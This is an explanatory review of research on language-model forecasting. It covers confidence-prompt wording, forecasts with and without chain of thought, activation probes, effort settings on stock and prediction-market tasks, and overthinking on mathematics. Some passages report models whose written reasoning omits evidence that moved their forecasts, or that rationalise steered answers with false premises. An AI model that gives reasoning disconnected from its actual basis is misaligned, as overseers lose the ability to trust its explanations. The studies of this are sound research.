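A model could easily misread the KalshiBench prompt as asking for confidence in its chosen answer. The prompt asks for confidence that "the answer" is "yes" right after the model has given its own answer. It then tells the model that if it is 70% confident, it should be correct about 70% of the time, which describes confidence in a chosen answer. A forecaster who puts the chance of "yes" at 10% and answers "no" should be correct 90% of the time, not 10%.

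Psychologists have long used both kinds of question. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* explains that in studies where people choose between two answers, they typically rate their confidence in the chosen one from 0.5, for a guess, to 1.0, for certainty. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's numbers fall in that range. The way a question is asked can also change the judgment. In *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, Ronis and Yates (1987) had people give probabilities for basketball games and general-knowledge statements in three ways. The method that included an irrelevant cue made people more overconfident and worse calibrated.

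Small changes in wording affect language models' confidence scores less than this episode might suggest. In *Look It Up* (2025), two requests with the same meaning produced scores with correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. *Calibration Is Not Enough* found somewhat more variation when researchers changed the scale or replaced "confidence" with "certainty" or "probability". But the two readings in KalshiBench differ in meaning, so a confident "no" gets a high number under one and a low number under the other.

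A clear prompt specifies what the number measures. For exam questions, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked for confidence "based on how likely your answer is to be correct" and explained what 0, 70 and 100 mean. For a forecast, it is simpler to ask for the probability that the event will happen, without a separate "yes" or "no".

Researchers can also catch the mistake before any outcome is known. The quickest check is to count how often a model answers "no" with a number above 50. Another is to ask about an event and its opposite in separate sessions, since the two probabilities should add to 100%. A model that is 90% sure the central bank won't cut rates should give 10% for a cut and 90% for no cut. If it instead states confidence in its own answer, it will give 90% both times.

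Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn this kind of check into a score. They treat a model's probabilities as betting odds and calculate the profit per dollar staked that someone betting against the model could guarantee. If a model gives 90% to both sides of a question, a bettor who sells both contracts collects $1.80 and pays out $1 whatever happens. That is a sure profit of 80 cents on $2 of stakes, or 0.40 per dollar. The averages for the 15 models they tested on stock returns ranged from 0.002 to 0.199, so a model that answered this way would score about twice the highest of these.

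## A trained forecaster's answers with and without its reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues, unlike Nel, compared forecasts made with and without reasoning. A model trained for forecasting answered the same questions about future events both after its normal chain of thought and with the chain of thought left empty. Reasoning made its answers slightly more accurate and barely changed its stated confidence.

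The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, and at Eternis, which trained the forecaster. Goodfire's AI research agent, Silico, ran the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed and edited the results.

### The questions and the forced answer

The questions come from OpenForesight, a public collection that Chandak, Goel and colleagues built from news reports for *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025). Language models turned each report into a question with a short answer, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. A blind guess is almost never right on these questions, unlike on yes-or-no questions, where it is right half the time. The main test set has 302 questions from May to August 2025. Most of the prompts include passages from five news articles, all published at least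 a month before the question resolved.

Sarfati and colleagues added 491 questions from late 2025 and 330 from early 2026, both based on Al Jazeera's reporting. The early-2026 prompts contain no articles. The model gives a short answer and a probability that the answer is right. Another language model then judges whether the answer matches the outcome, so "the FBI" counts as a match for "Federal Bureau of Investigation".

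The forced-answer test used Eternis-Forecaster 32B and collected ten answers per question with reasoning and ten without. For the answers without reasoning, the model was given an empty reasoning section.

Lack of practice at forced answers is probably less of a concern here than for other reasoning models. The smaller Eternis forecaster is built on Qwen3-8B, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training Qwen3 models to answer directly after an empty reasoning section. Sarfati and colleagues describe the 32B model only as a larger member of the same family.

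The exact prompt can still affect accuracy even when a model does no reasoning. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), several models that take images and video were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate with an empty thought than in their official no-thinking mode. The forecasting prompt also includes an instruction to think step by step, which the model cannot follow in a forced answer. If such prompt details made the forced answers less accurate, reasoning would look more useful than it is.

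### Mostly the same answers and the same confidence

The table compares the forced answers with the reasoned ones. The "usual" answer is the most common one the model gave after reasoning.

| | Main test set | Late 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer matches the usual one | 67% | 64% | 56% |
| Rank correlation between forced and reasoned confidence | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Reasoning probably changed fewer answers than the mismatches suggest, because reasoned answers to the same question also differ from one another. In the 8B model, the most common answer made up 66% of ten attempts at the least random sampling setting and 30% at the most random. If the 32B model varies similarly, two of its reasoned answers to the same question would often differ too.

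A rank correlation measures only whether questions keep the same order of confidence with and without reasoning, so it would be just as high if reasoning had added ten points to every answer. Sarfati and colleagues also found no systematic shift in the average confidence for each question. On the climate statements, by contrast, a few hundred tokens of reasoning raised the confidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash attributed to scientists.

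The 8B forecaster is overconfident, since its stated confidence averages about 50% but its accuracy is only about 37%. If the 32B model is also overconfident, it must already be overconfident before it starts reasoning. Reasoning would then have slightly narrowed the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, by raising accuracy without changing confidence.

Reasoning might still have made the forecaster's confidence in individual answers more accurate. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. On questions unlike its training data, its confidence rose by an average of 4.97 points when the answer was right and fell by 3.61 when it was wrong. These changes are useful, but they would nearly cancel out when averaged over a test where about a third of the answers are right,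 and they are small enough to leave a high rank correlation. The forecaster's published results therefore don't rule out a similar adjustment.

The Eternis models are also limited evidence about other reasoning models. Their developer trained them on the outcomes of forecasting questions, and according to the prompt, their score depends on the stated probability as well as the answer. A model trained on correctness alone may behave differently.

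### What reasoning added

Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the main test set and by less on the newer questions. The rule of thumb used for the climate test gives a standard error of about 2.7 points for a difference on 302 shared questions. Collecting ten answers per question should reduce that error, but the gain is so small that its size is still uncertain.

Sarfati and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to possible answers before and after reasoning. On 67% of questions, reasoning concentrated more probability on the leading answer. (These are not necessarily the same 67% on which the forced and usual answers matched.) Reasoning therefore made the model favor one answer more strongly without raising its stated probability of being right.

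When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the correct answer only 4% of the time. It led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time and to a different wrong answer the other 24%. The correct answer was usually not among the initial candidates, so the model would have had to come up with it while reasoning.

The forced answer was wrong on about two thirds of the questions, so the corrections added about 2.7 points of accuracy. If the net gain was 1.9 points, reasoning turned right answers into wrong ones on fewer than 1% of questions. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different ways of reading the model's answer, but it gives little sign that reasoning led the model to drop good forecasts.

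The forced-answer method can detect reasoning that makes a large difference. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied it to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, stopping each chain of thought at various points and asking for the answer. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions that mostly test recall, forced answers were already accurate near the start. On the graduate science questions in GPQA-Diamond, they began around chance and improved gradually as the reasoning continued. The Eternis model's news forecasts look more like the MMLU results.

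There is some evidence that a model's early answer helps produce its final one, rather than just happening to match it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before the chain of thought began. When they altered that activity to favor another answer, the model often wrote reasoning for the new answer that contained false premises or didn't support it.

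### Deciding when to skip the reasoning

If the first answer is usually the last, a cheap look at it might show when reasoning is unnecessary. Sarfati and colleagues took the eight most probable forced answers to each question, rescaled their probabilities $p_i$ to add up to 1, and measured how spread out they were with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy is 0 if one answer has all the probability, 0.33 for a 90–10 split between two answers, 0.69 for an even split between two, and 2.08 if all eight are equally likely. The 302 questions were then divided into thirds.

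| Spread of the first answer | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 54% | 56% |
| Medium | 35% | 39% |
| Large | 9% | 13% |

The spread is a good guide to accuracy, but even when it was small and the model had nearly settled on one answer, the model was wrong more than 40% of the time. Part of the difference between groups comes from the articles, because the correct answer appeared in the prompt for 16% of the questions with a small spread and 5% of those with a large one. This can't explain all of it. Even if the model got all of those 16% right, it must also have been right on about 48% of the other small-spread questions.

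The paper's numbers don't support the claim in one of its captions that reasoning helps only in the middle group. The gain is 4 points in both the middle and last groups, and with about 100 questions in each group, none of the three gains is clearly different from the others. The three gains also average 3.3 points, not 1.9. Rounding could lower that average only to 2.3, so the two results must come from somewhat different calculations.

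The researchers use a simple classifier to decide when to skip reasoning. It computes a score from the entropy and three other measures from the forced answer: the probability of the leading candidate, its lead over the second, and the number of distinct answers. The model answers at once if the score is above a fixed cutoff and otherwise reasons as usual.

On held-out questions, this rule cut generated tokens by 30–47% and kept accuracy within about a point of always reasoning. But if reasoning adds 1.9 points on average, skipping it on a random 40% of questions would lower accuracy by only about 0.8 points, so the small loss is less impressive than it sounds. The rule did better than random skipping and better than a rule based on stated confidence, which reflects how hard a question is, not whether reasoning would change the answer.

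Other researchers save tokens by stopping the reasoning partway through instead of skipping it. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that, in five models, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the model first reached its final answer. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when its internal activity indicated enough confidence. This saved 68% of tokens on MMLU and 50% on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 97% of the original accuracy on each. Stopping early suits questions like those in GPQA-Diamond better than skipping the reasoning, because it preserves the reasoning that finds the answer.

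Sarfati and colleagues suggest fetching more articles for questions with a large spread, since the model gets few of those questions right with or without reasoning. They have not tested this.

### Removing an article from the prompt

A forecaster's written reasoning could still help a user see which evidence the forecast depends on. To test this, Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the 8B model's prompts and compared the new forecasts and reasoning with the originals. They made 1,303 comparisons from 354 questions, averaging the stated probability over three attempts per prompt.

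The average probability moved by more than 5 points in 460 comparisons, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning did not change. Across all comparisons, the size of the change in the forecast correlated only weakly with the size of the change in the reasoning (0.215).

Here, "did not change" means that removing the article altered the text's words and character sequences no more than rerunning the same prompt did. Because this measures only similarity of wording, it could barely register a rewritten sentence that reverses the argument, and it could show a large change when the same argument is completely reworded.

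Some of the 460 movements may also be due to chance, because the model's stated probability varies between attempts. If it typically varied by 6 or 7 points, two averages of three attempts would differ by more than 5 points about 35% of the time even with the same articles, which matches the share observed. The 23% is therefore a tentative estimate of how often an article influences a forecast without affecting the reasoning.

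The forecaster was much more open about evidence that the researchers planted, but it usually still accepted that evidence. They had Claude Sonnet write one misleading article for each of 489 questions and added it to the prompt. The forecaster accepted the false evidence and cited it openly on 81.2% of the questions, mentioned the article but resisted it on 14.7%, and followed the article without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

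### Reading confidence from internal activity

The researchers also tried to estimate the model's chance of being right without asking it. They trained a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict from the model's activations whether its final answer would be correct. Activations are the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Training the probe doesn't alter the model.

They trained probes for the 8B forecaster and for two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, and compared them with the models' stated confidence.

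| Model | ECE, probe | ECE, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

The probe was better calibrated than the forecaster's stated confidence, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the forecaster stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on thousands of questions with known outcomes, which were not used to correct the stated confidence. Recalibrating the stated confidence might fix much of the overconfidence without a probe. In a separate mathematics test on another model, recalibrated stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

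For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe also discriminated better, an improvement that recalibration could not have produced. The probe kept its advantage after the researchers excluded attempts in which the reasoning had already stated a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage that remained after a similar check was too small to distinguish from chance.

The probes also support the forced-answer result. Their AUROC was already about 0.76 when applied to the forecaster's activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. Most of the information that separated right forecasts from wrong ones was therefore available before the chain of thought began.

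Sarfati and colleagues call the probes "lie detectors" because they tracked changes in the forecast better than the reasoning text did. In the 107 cases where removing an article left the reasoning unchanged, the probe moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. This doesn't show that the model was lying. It also doesn't show that removing the article caused the change, since a chance difference between attempts could affect both the probe and the stated probability.

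### Removing the reasons from a second model's input

Another experiment removed something different, though it appears to show that reasoning matters far more to forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 search the web and forecast groups of related events. For each event, it gave a probability, a brief explanation, reasons for and against, and the main uncertainties. A second model, trained for the purpose, then read the whole group of forecasts and revised the probabilities to make them more accurate and consistent with each other.

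On 1,587 test questions, the second model improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. When Yuan and colleagues retrained it without GPT-5.1's written reasons and evidence, the improvement shrank to 2.7%. Both versions started from the same GPT-5.1 forecasts, made with its reasoning on. The result therefore shows that the written reasons and evidence contained useful information missing from GPT-5.1's probabilities, but it doesn't show that writing them improved its forecasts.

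Part of that information came from the web searches, so the experiment also can't separate the value of the reasoning from that of the evidence it contained. The second model used both with its own thinking turned off, and Yuan and colleagues took each revised forecast directly from the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no".

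## Higher effort settings on market questions and stock rankings

Several groups have changed a model's effort setting and scored the results against real outcomes. Higher effort has mostly helped on questions about events, where the model has news to work with, but it has produced no reliable gain on stock rankings.

### Ranking 100 stocks a day

Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, had three models rank the same 100 heavily traded US stocks on each of 241 trading days in 2024. The models were DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each request covered 25 stocks. For each one, the model gave a score $q$ from −1 to +1 for its expected return over the next five trading days, relative to the other stocks, and a confidence $c$ from 0 to 1. A fixed formula turned these into a trading signal:

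$$s = q\,(0.5 + 0.5\,c).$$

A score of 0.8 with 50% confidence therefore counts as 0.6. A simulated portfolio bought the ten stocks with the highest signals and sold short the ten with the lowest, profiting if their prices fell. It held each position for five days. Because the two sides were the same size, a general rise or fall in the market largely canceled out. Every purchase or sale cost 10 basis points, or 0.10% of the amount traded.

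The models received three kinds of input. The first was purely numerical (past returns, volatility, trading volume and similar measures), with random codes in place of company names. The second was news articles, and the third was the same articles with names, tickers and dates masked.

DeepSeek ran at effort settings of none, low, high and maximum. GPT ran at none and low. Gemini ran at minimal and low, because its reasoning can't be reliably turned off. The table shows how much the daily return after costs changed when effort went from each model's lowest setting to low. The last column gives the smallest true effect that the test had an 80% chance of detecting. All figures are in basis points per day.

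| Model | Input | Change with low effort | 95% interval | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Numbers | +6.2 | −7.2 to 19.6 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek | News | +0.4 | −9.0 to 9.8 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek | Masked news | +1.4 | −6.8 to 9.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT | Numbers | +3.5 | −2.5 to 9.6 | 8.7 |
| GPT | News | −0.6 | −5.9 to 4.7 | 7.5 |
| GPT | Masked news | +0.04 | −4.3 to 4.4 | 6.2 |
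| Gemini | Numbers | +0.8 | −6.2 to 7.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemini | News | −0.1 | −8.1 to 7.8 | 11.4 |
| Gemini | Masked news | −1.1 | −8.4 to 6.2 | 10.4 |

All nine intervals include zero. They are also very wide. Chen and Wang decided in advance that a gain of 0.25 basis points a day would be worth having, which adds up to about 0.6 percentage points over the year. The most precise of the nine comparisons could reliably detect only an effect of 6.2 basis points a day, or about 15 points over the year. Precision improves with the square root of the number of trading days, so detecting a gain of 0.25 would take about

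$$\left(\frac{6.2}{0.25}\right)^2 \approx 615$$

years of similar data. Chen and Wang accordingly call all nine results inconclusive and don't claim that reasoning has no effect.

They still recommend the lowest effort as the default, because reasoning is certain to add cost and its benefit is unproven. The cost is a weak argument, at least for GPT, because low effort added 38 cents to the bill for a full year of numerical rankings, while a gain of 0.25 basis points a day on a $100,000 portfolio would be worth about $600.

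### How much the models reasoned

"Low" effort meant very different amounts of reasoning for the three models. GPT used 371,323 reasoning tokens in the whole study, and half of its 8,088 requests were at low effort, so it averaged at most 92 tokens per low-effort request, or fewer than four per stock. The same calculation gives at most about 2,000 per request for Gemini. DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 per request over its three reasoning levels. The GPT comparisons therefore provide almost no evidence about extended reasoning, and only DeepSeek's results bear on very long chains of thought.

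Chen and Wang also ran every DeepSeek request three times at each level on 48 of the dates, which they chose without looking at the returns. The table gives the average change in daily return compared with no reasoning, again in basis points.

| Input | Low | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | −0.5 | −3.4 | −4.9 |
| News | −8.5 | −8.7 | −4.1 |
| Masked news | −9.0 | −7.7 | −8.2 |

The drop at low effort on masked news is the only result the study counts as harm, because its whole 95% interval (−16.2 to −1.8) is below zero. The change was negative in all three runs.

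I doubt this shows that reasoning hurts in general. Over the full year, the same comparison was slightly positive, at +1.4, so low effort must have done better than no reasoning on average over the rest of the year. Three runs on the same dates average out the randomness in the model's answers, but they don't add market days, and all the positions together covered only 68 days of returns. There were also nine such comparisons across the three models, and if effort made no difference, the chance that at least one would look this extreme is about one in eight. The figures in each row of the table also share a baseline, so if the model happened to pick well without reasoning on those dates, every other level would look bad.

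### Different runs, different stocks

On masked news, the effect of low effort changed sign across repeated runs for both models, so testing either model only once could have led to a confident but wrong conclusion. For GPT, the effect was +5.8 basis points in the first run, −6.7 in the second and −2.4 in the third. For Gemini, it was +1.8, +7.9 and −0.6.

The scores were fairly stable, but the portfolio held only the top and bottom ten stocks, and small changes in score moved stocks in and out of those groups. No two GPT or Gemini runs picked exactly the same stocks on any date. Reasoning made Gemini's choices less repeatable on all three kinds of input. With numerical inputs, two Gemini runs shared about 14 of their 20 picks at minimal effort and only about 11 at low effort. Reasoning made almost no difference to how repeatable GPT's choices were, as one would expect when GPT used only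 92 tokens of reasoning.

Low effort helped Gemini follow the required answer format. Unusable responses on the news task fell from 54 to 14 out of 964, but returns didn't improve.

### Did the models remember 2024?

All three models are recent enough that their training data almost certainly covers 2024. A model that recognized a company and a news event might remember what the stock did next. Masking the names makes recognition harder but, as Chen and Wang acknowledge, can't rule it out.

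The models had the same memory at both effort levels, though, so memory would distort the comparison only if reasoning changed how much of it they used. If longer reasoning helped the models recall 2024 prices, the benefit should have been largest for news with the names left in, but all three estimates for that news are close to zero. The models also can't have been recalling much that was useful, because 13 of the 18 portfolios at the two lowest effort levels lost money on average. Memory therefore casts more doubt on the five profitable portfolios than on the comparison between effort levels.

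*Quant-Arena* (2026) also used 2024 as its test year, but it had models design trading strategies instead of ranking stocks. The highest effort level scored best for three of nine models, which is about what chance would produce. If effort made no difference and each model had three to five levels, the highest would score best for two or three of the nine. Scores changed substantially in both directions. Gemini scored 43.0 out of 100 at its best setting and 35.4 at its highest. But at its two highest settings, OpenAI's Astra added a rule that kept it in cash on 70–75% of days, and its score rose from 43.7 to 51.3. A single design choice like this can account for most of the difference between two settings, and one test year isn't enough to tell whether the choice was good or just lucky.

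### GPT-5.4 on prediction markets

Stock returns over five days are close to unpredictable, so reasoning may not have been able to help much. But a careful reader of the news can partly answer many prediction market questions. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high effort on 90 Polymarket questions that resolved in May 2026, using two procedures. In the plain one, Think & Search, the model alternates between reasoning and web searches and then states a probability. In the other, AuditForecast, the model has to build its probability in stages.

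The plain forecaster was markedly worse at low effort, while AuditForecast changed much less and had the better Brier score at all three levels. Cao and colleagues chart these scores without listing them. They do list the scores from their main test, which used medium effort and many more questions (lower is better):

| GPT-5.4, medium effort | Polymarket (562 questions) | Kalshi (220 questions) |
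|---|---|---|
| Think & Search | 0.134 | 0.103 |
| Market price at the time | 0.149 | 0.106 |
| AuditForecast | 0.123 | 0.087 |

AuditForecast first has the model find a base probability $p_0$, using a standard formula if one fits the question. The model then lists developments that the formula leaves out and gives each one a multiplier, above 1 if it favors "yes" and below 1 if it favors "no". The multipliers apply to the odds, $p/(1-p)$:

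$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \cdots$$

This is Bayes' rule, provided the developments are independent given the outcome. The instructions therefore tell the model to merge any two that have the same cause.

One question was whether Apple's stock would close above $300 on May 19. The model found an overnight price of $296.71 and estimated that the stock typically moves 1.53% in a day. If price changes follow a bell curve with no upward or downward trend, the chance of closing above $300 is 23.6%, or odds of 0.308. The model then multiplied these odds by 0.85 for weak stock futures, 0.78 because the price had repeatedly passed $300 and fallen back, and 1.12 for good earnings, which gave odds of 0.229, or a probability of 19%. Three research agents that weighed the evidence in prose gave probabilities of 43%, 45% and 75%. Apple closed below $300.

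One outcome can't show that 19% was the better forecast, but the example shows why the procedure might depend less on effort. Once the model has chosen a formula, it can calculate much of what the plain forecaster has to judge. On 369 questions about whether a value would pass a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and the multipliers improved this only to 0.094. The test on ages at death may also have suited reasoning models because calculation could replace much of the judgment.

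It's less clear what went wrong with the plain forecaster at low effort. The effort setting affects how much a model searches as well as how much it reasons, so the low-effort forecaster may have reasoned too little about its evidence or had less of it. One fact can change a forecast considerably. On the Apple question, the same formula gives 32% if it starts from the previous day's close of $297.84 instead of the overnight price. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to give the model the same articles at every effort level. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because many of these questions concern stock prices in the same few weeks, and one piece of news can decide many of them at once.

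### Eight pairs of bots

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs FutureEval, a tournament for automated forecasters, or bots. Its own 65 entries, which use the same prompt but different models or search tools, come close to that experiment. In most of these bots, a news service collects the articles first and the model reads a summary, so a higher effort setting doesn't bring in more evidence. The model forecasts five times, and the bot submits a combination of the five.

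Eight of the models in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* ran in both a standard and a higher-reasoning version, and the higher-reasoning version scored better in all eight pairs. If the extra reasoning made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. The largest published gap was for GPT-5.1, which scored 11.3 at high effort and 4.6 at its standard setting. Scores are based on 100 times the logarithm of the probability a bot gave to the actual outcome, so a gap of 6.7 points means about 7% more probability on that outcome, such as 64% instead of 60%. The gaps for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were between 2 and 3 points.

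This is the best evidence that more reasoning improves forecasts. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes severely, so the higher-reasoning bots can't have won just by making more extreme forecasts. But all the bots answered the same 300 or so questions, so a run of unusual outcomes could have skewed the results for several pairs in the same direction. Even the lower-reasoning bots also did some reasoning, because the shared prompt requires every bot to write down the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer before it gives a probability.

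The result also doesn't contradict the small benefit Sarfati and colleagues found from letting their forecaster reason, because the published gaps between these bots are small too.

### What the strongest bots do

The best bots are now about as good as professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier. The difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but the p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so either side could still have a real lead of several points.

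GreeneiBot2, which won the spring season, runs several search services in parallel, has models write research reports on each question, and combines forecasts from multiple runs. Metaculus' *FutureEval*, an overview of the benchmark, reports that winning bots used an average of 1.7 research sources, versus 1.0 for the others. Most winners also average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap extreme probabilities.

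None of this shows which habits cause the good results. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* compared 33 features of about 40 bots with their scores, and no correlation was significant after correction for the number of tests. The strongest correlation was with using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast (0.42). Bots whose makers had concentrated on reasoning instead of research did slightly worse (−0.26). Averaging several forecasts had a weak negative correlation with score (−0.19), even though most winners do it.

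Averaging removes some of the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't remove mistakes that every run shares or make up for weak bots in a team. In the summer season, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points worse than the professionals, while the team of the top ten almost matched them. In the stock study, averaging the scores from three runs before picking stocks also didn't produce a reliable gain from reasoning.

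Prompts seem to matter less than the model. Metaculus found that prompting alone can't bring a weaker model up to the level of the best ones, and that the design of the whole system around the model helps about as much as nine months of progress in the models. In the survey, neither explicit base rates (0.02) nor having the model criticize its own forecast (−0.07) was clearly related to the score. AuditForecast did improve forecasts using explicit base rates, but it combines them with code, targeted searches and a fixed rule for updating.

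### What evidence adds

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the value of evidence more directly in *Forecast-Dojo*. They had 12 models forecast 230 Polymarket events, each at several dates before it resolved, with and without research tools. The tools let a model run calculations and search and read news published up to the forecast date.

All 12 models had better Brier scores with the tools. With them, the average score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, and most of the improvement came at dates with more new evidence. Without the tools, forecasts didn't improve as the event approached. (These scores are much higher than those for yes-or-no questions because most of the events have several possible outcomes, and the errors for each outcome add up.)

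Ye and colleagues kept only events that their news archive covered well, so research probably looks more useful here than it would on a random question. Even with the tools, the best model scored 0.546, worse than the market's 0.498. GPT-5.4 beat the market in Cao and colleagues' test, but Ye and colleagues' market may have been harder to beat because they also left out events with too little trading for the price to be reliable.

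More evidence doesn't always improve forecasts. Lee and colleagues found that web search improved the overall performance of all ten of their models on Kalshi markets, but made forecasts worse in 12% of the combinations of model and date. Ye and colleagues let models carry notes on their evidence and current view from one date to the next. The notes cut research costs by a median of 24%, but improved the forecasts of only six of the 12 models.

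## Mathematics and puzzles: correct answers abandoned during long reasoning

Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can stop a model's chain of thought at any point, ask for an answer and check whether it is correct. This shows whether the model had the right answer and later abandoned it. When a model is reasoning about an election or a stock, nobody can tell at the time whether it is moving toward the right forecast or away from it.

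Much of the research on overthinking measures wasted tokens, a milder problem than abandoning a correct answer. *DyCon* (2026) used a language model to mark the step in other models' reasoning where the correct answer first appeared. That step came a median of 33% of the way through for QwQ-32B and 43% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Reasoning past that point takes extra time and money but does no harm if the final answer stays the same. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models write too much on trivial problems and often fail to recognize that they have already reached a correct answer.

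Extra reasoning counts as damaging only when a model reaches a right answer and then gives a wrong final one. Mathematics and puzzle tests can show how often this happens, which is very hard to see in judgments under uncertainty. These tests don't measure calibration, because they don't score stated confidence.

### Making a model keep going

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled the length of reasoning in two open models with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B. They set budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, in steps of 500. If a model began to end its reasoning before reaching the budget, they added the word "Wait" to the reasoning. When it reached the budget, they closed the reasoning and made it answer.

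On 60 problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition for high school students, the R1 model's accuracy rose from 28.2% with 500 tokens to 55.8% with 12,000, then fell to 54.9% with 16,000. On 198 graduate-level science questions, its accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000.

The best token budget depended on the difficulty of the problem. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems graded from Level 1 to Level 5, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for Level 1 and about 7,500 for Level 5. A single budget for every problem will therefore cut off reasoning too early on some problems and let it run too long on others. At the smallest budgets, accuracy was lower mostly because the model was interrupted before it had finished.

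Zhou and colleagues tracked changes to individual answers with the flip ratio, which is the number that changed from right to wrong divided by the number that changed from wrong to right. Suppose a model has 60 of 100 problems right at 10,000 tokens. With more reasoning, it gets 10 of those wrong and corrects 7 others. The flip ratio is 10/7, or 1.43, and accuracy falls from 60% to 57%. Any ratio above 1 means that accuracy fell, but the ratio doesn't measure by how much. The same 17 changes among 1,000 problems would lower accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

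The ratio also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If accuracy is $A$, each right answer has a chance $l$ of being lost, and each wrong one has a chance $g$ of being corrected, then

$$\text{flip ratio} = \frac{A\,l}{(1-A)\,g}.$$

With $l = 3\%$ and $g = 15\%$, the ratio is 0.2 when half the answers are right and 1.8 when 90% are. The model keeps right answers and corrects wrong ones at the same rates in both cases, but in the second it has fewer mistakes to correct. This could explain why the ratio passed 1 at about 2,000 tokens on the two easiest levels but not until about 8,000 on the hardest. The earlier crossing doesn't necessarily mean that easy problems make a model more likely to abandon a right answer.

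Zhou and colleagues also read 80 of the right-to-wrong changes. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected its correct answer. In one counting problem, it had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens, then reasoned that it might have overcounted and ended with 198. Zhou and colleagues don't report a similar reading of the wrong-to-right changes, which may contain just as much reconsidering. Adding "Wait" could also have prompted the model to reconsider, since people often write it just before correcting themselves.

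### Numbers that don't fit together

The flip counts for AIME cannot be right as described. From 12,000 tokens on, the paper counts 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. A problem can change more than once, but its changes must alternate in direction, so the difference of 55 must equal the net number of problems lost. That would be 55 of the 60 problems, but the reported 0.9-point fall in accuracy amounts to about half a problem. The number of changes from right to wrong also grows as the starting point moves later, which is impossible if each count covers everything from that point onward.

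A score can't include half a problem if each problem has one answer per budget, so the accuracies must be averages of some kind, which the paper doesn't explain. They show a clear gain up to about 8,000 tokens and then a leveling off. The decline at the end is too small to rely on.

To check that forcing hadn't created the effect, Zhou and colleagues let the R1 model decide for itself when to stop. Accuracy was 54.2% for answers with 6,000 to 8,000 tokens of reasoning and 47.3% for those with 12,000 to 16,000. In the forced runs, accuracy fell similarly, from 53.8% to 48.2%. The researchers conclude that overthinking also occurs without forcing.

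The fall in the natural runs is weak evidence for this, because the model wrote more on harder problems. Level 4 and 5 problems accounted for 78% of the answers longer than 8,000 tokens but make up only 52% of MATH-500. The paper also suggests that the model writes more when it is uncertain. The forced figures may have a similar flaw. Accuracy on AIME rose between 6,000 and 12,000 forced tokens, so a fall over the same range suggests a different mix of problems.

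The flip ratios beyond 10,000 tokens, 1.31 in natural reasoning and 1.42 in forced reasoning, are more relevant because they compare answers to the same problem over time. But the paper doesn't report the counts behind them, so losses might outnumber gains by only a handful of answers.

The model's accuracy also seems low, which is a further reason for caution. The accuracies by natural length add up to 309 correct answers on the 560 problems in MATH-500 and AIME combined. Even if all 309 were on MATH-500, the model would have scored only 62% there. In a separate study described below, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 77% on a sample of MATH-500 that excluded the two easiest levels.

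### The first point at which the answer was right

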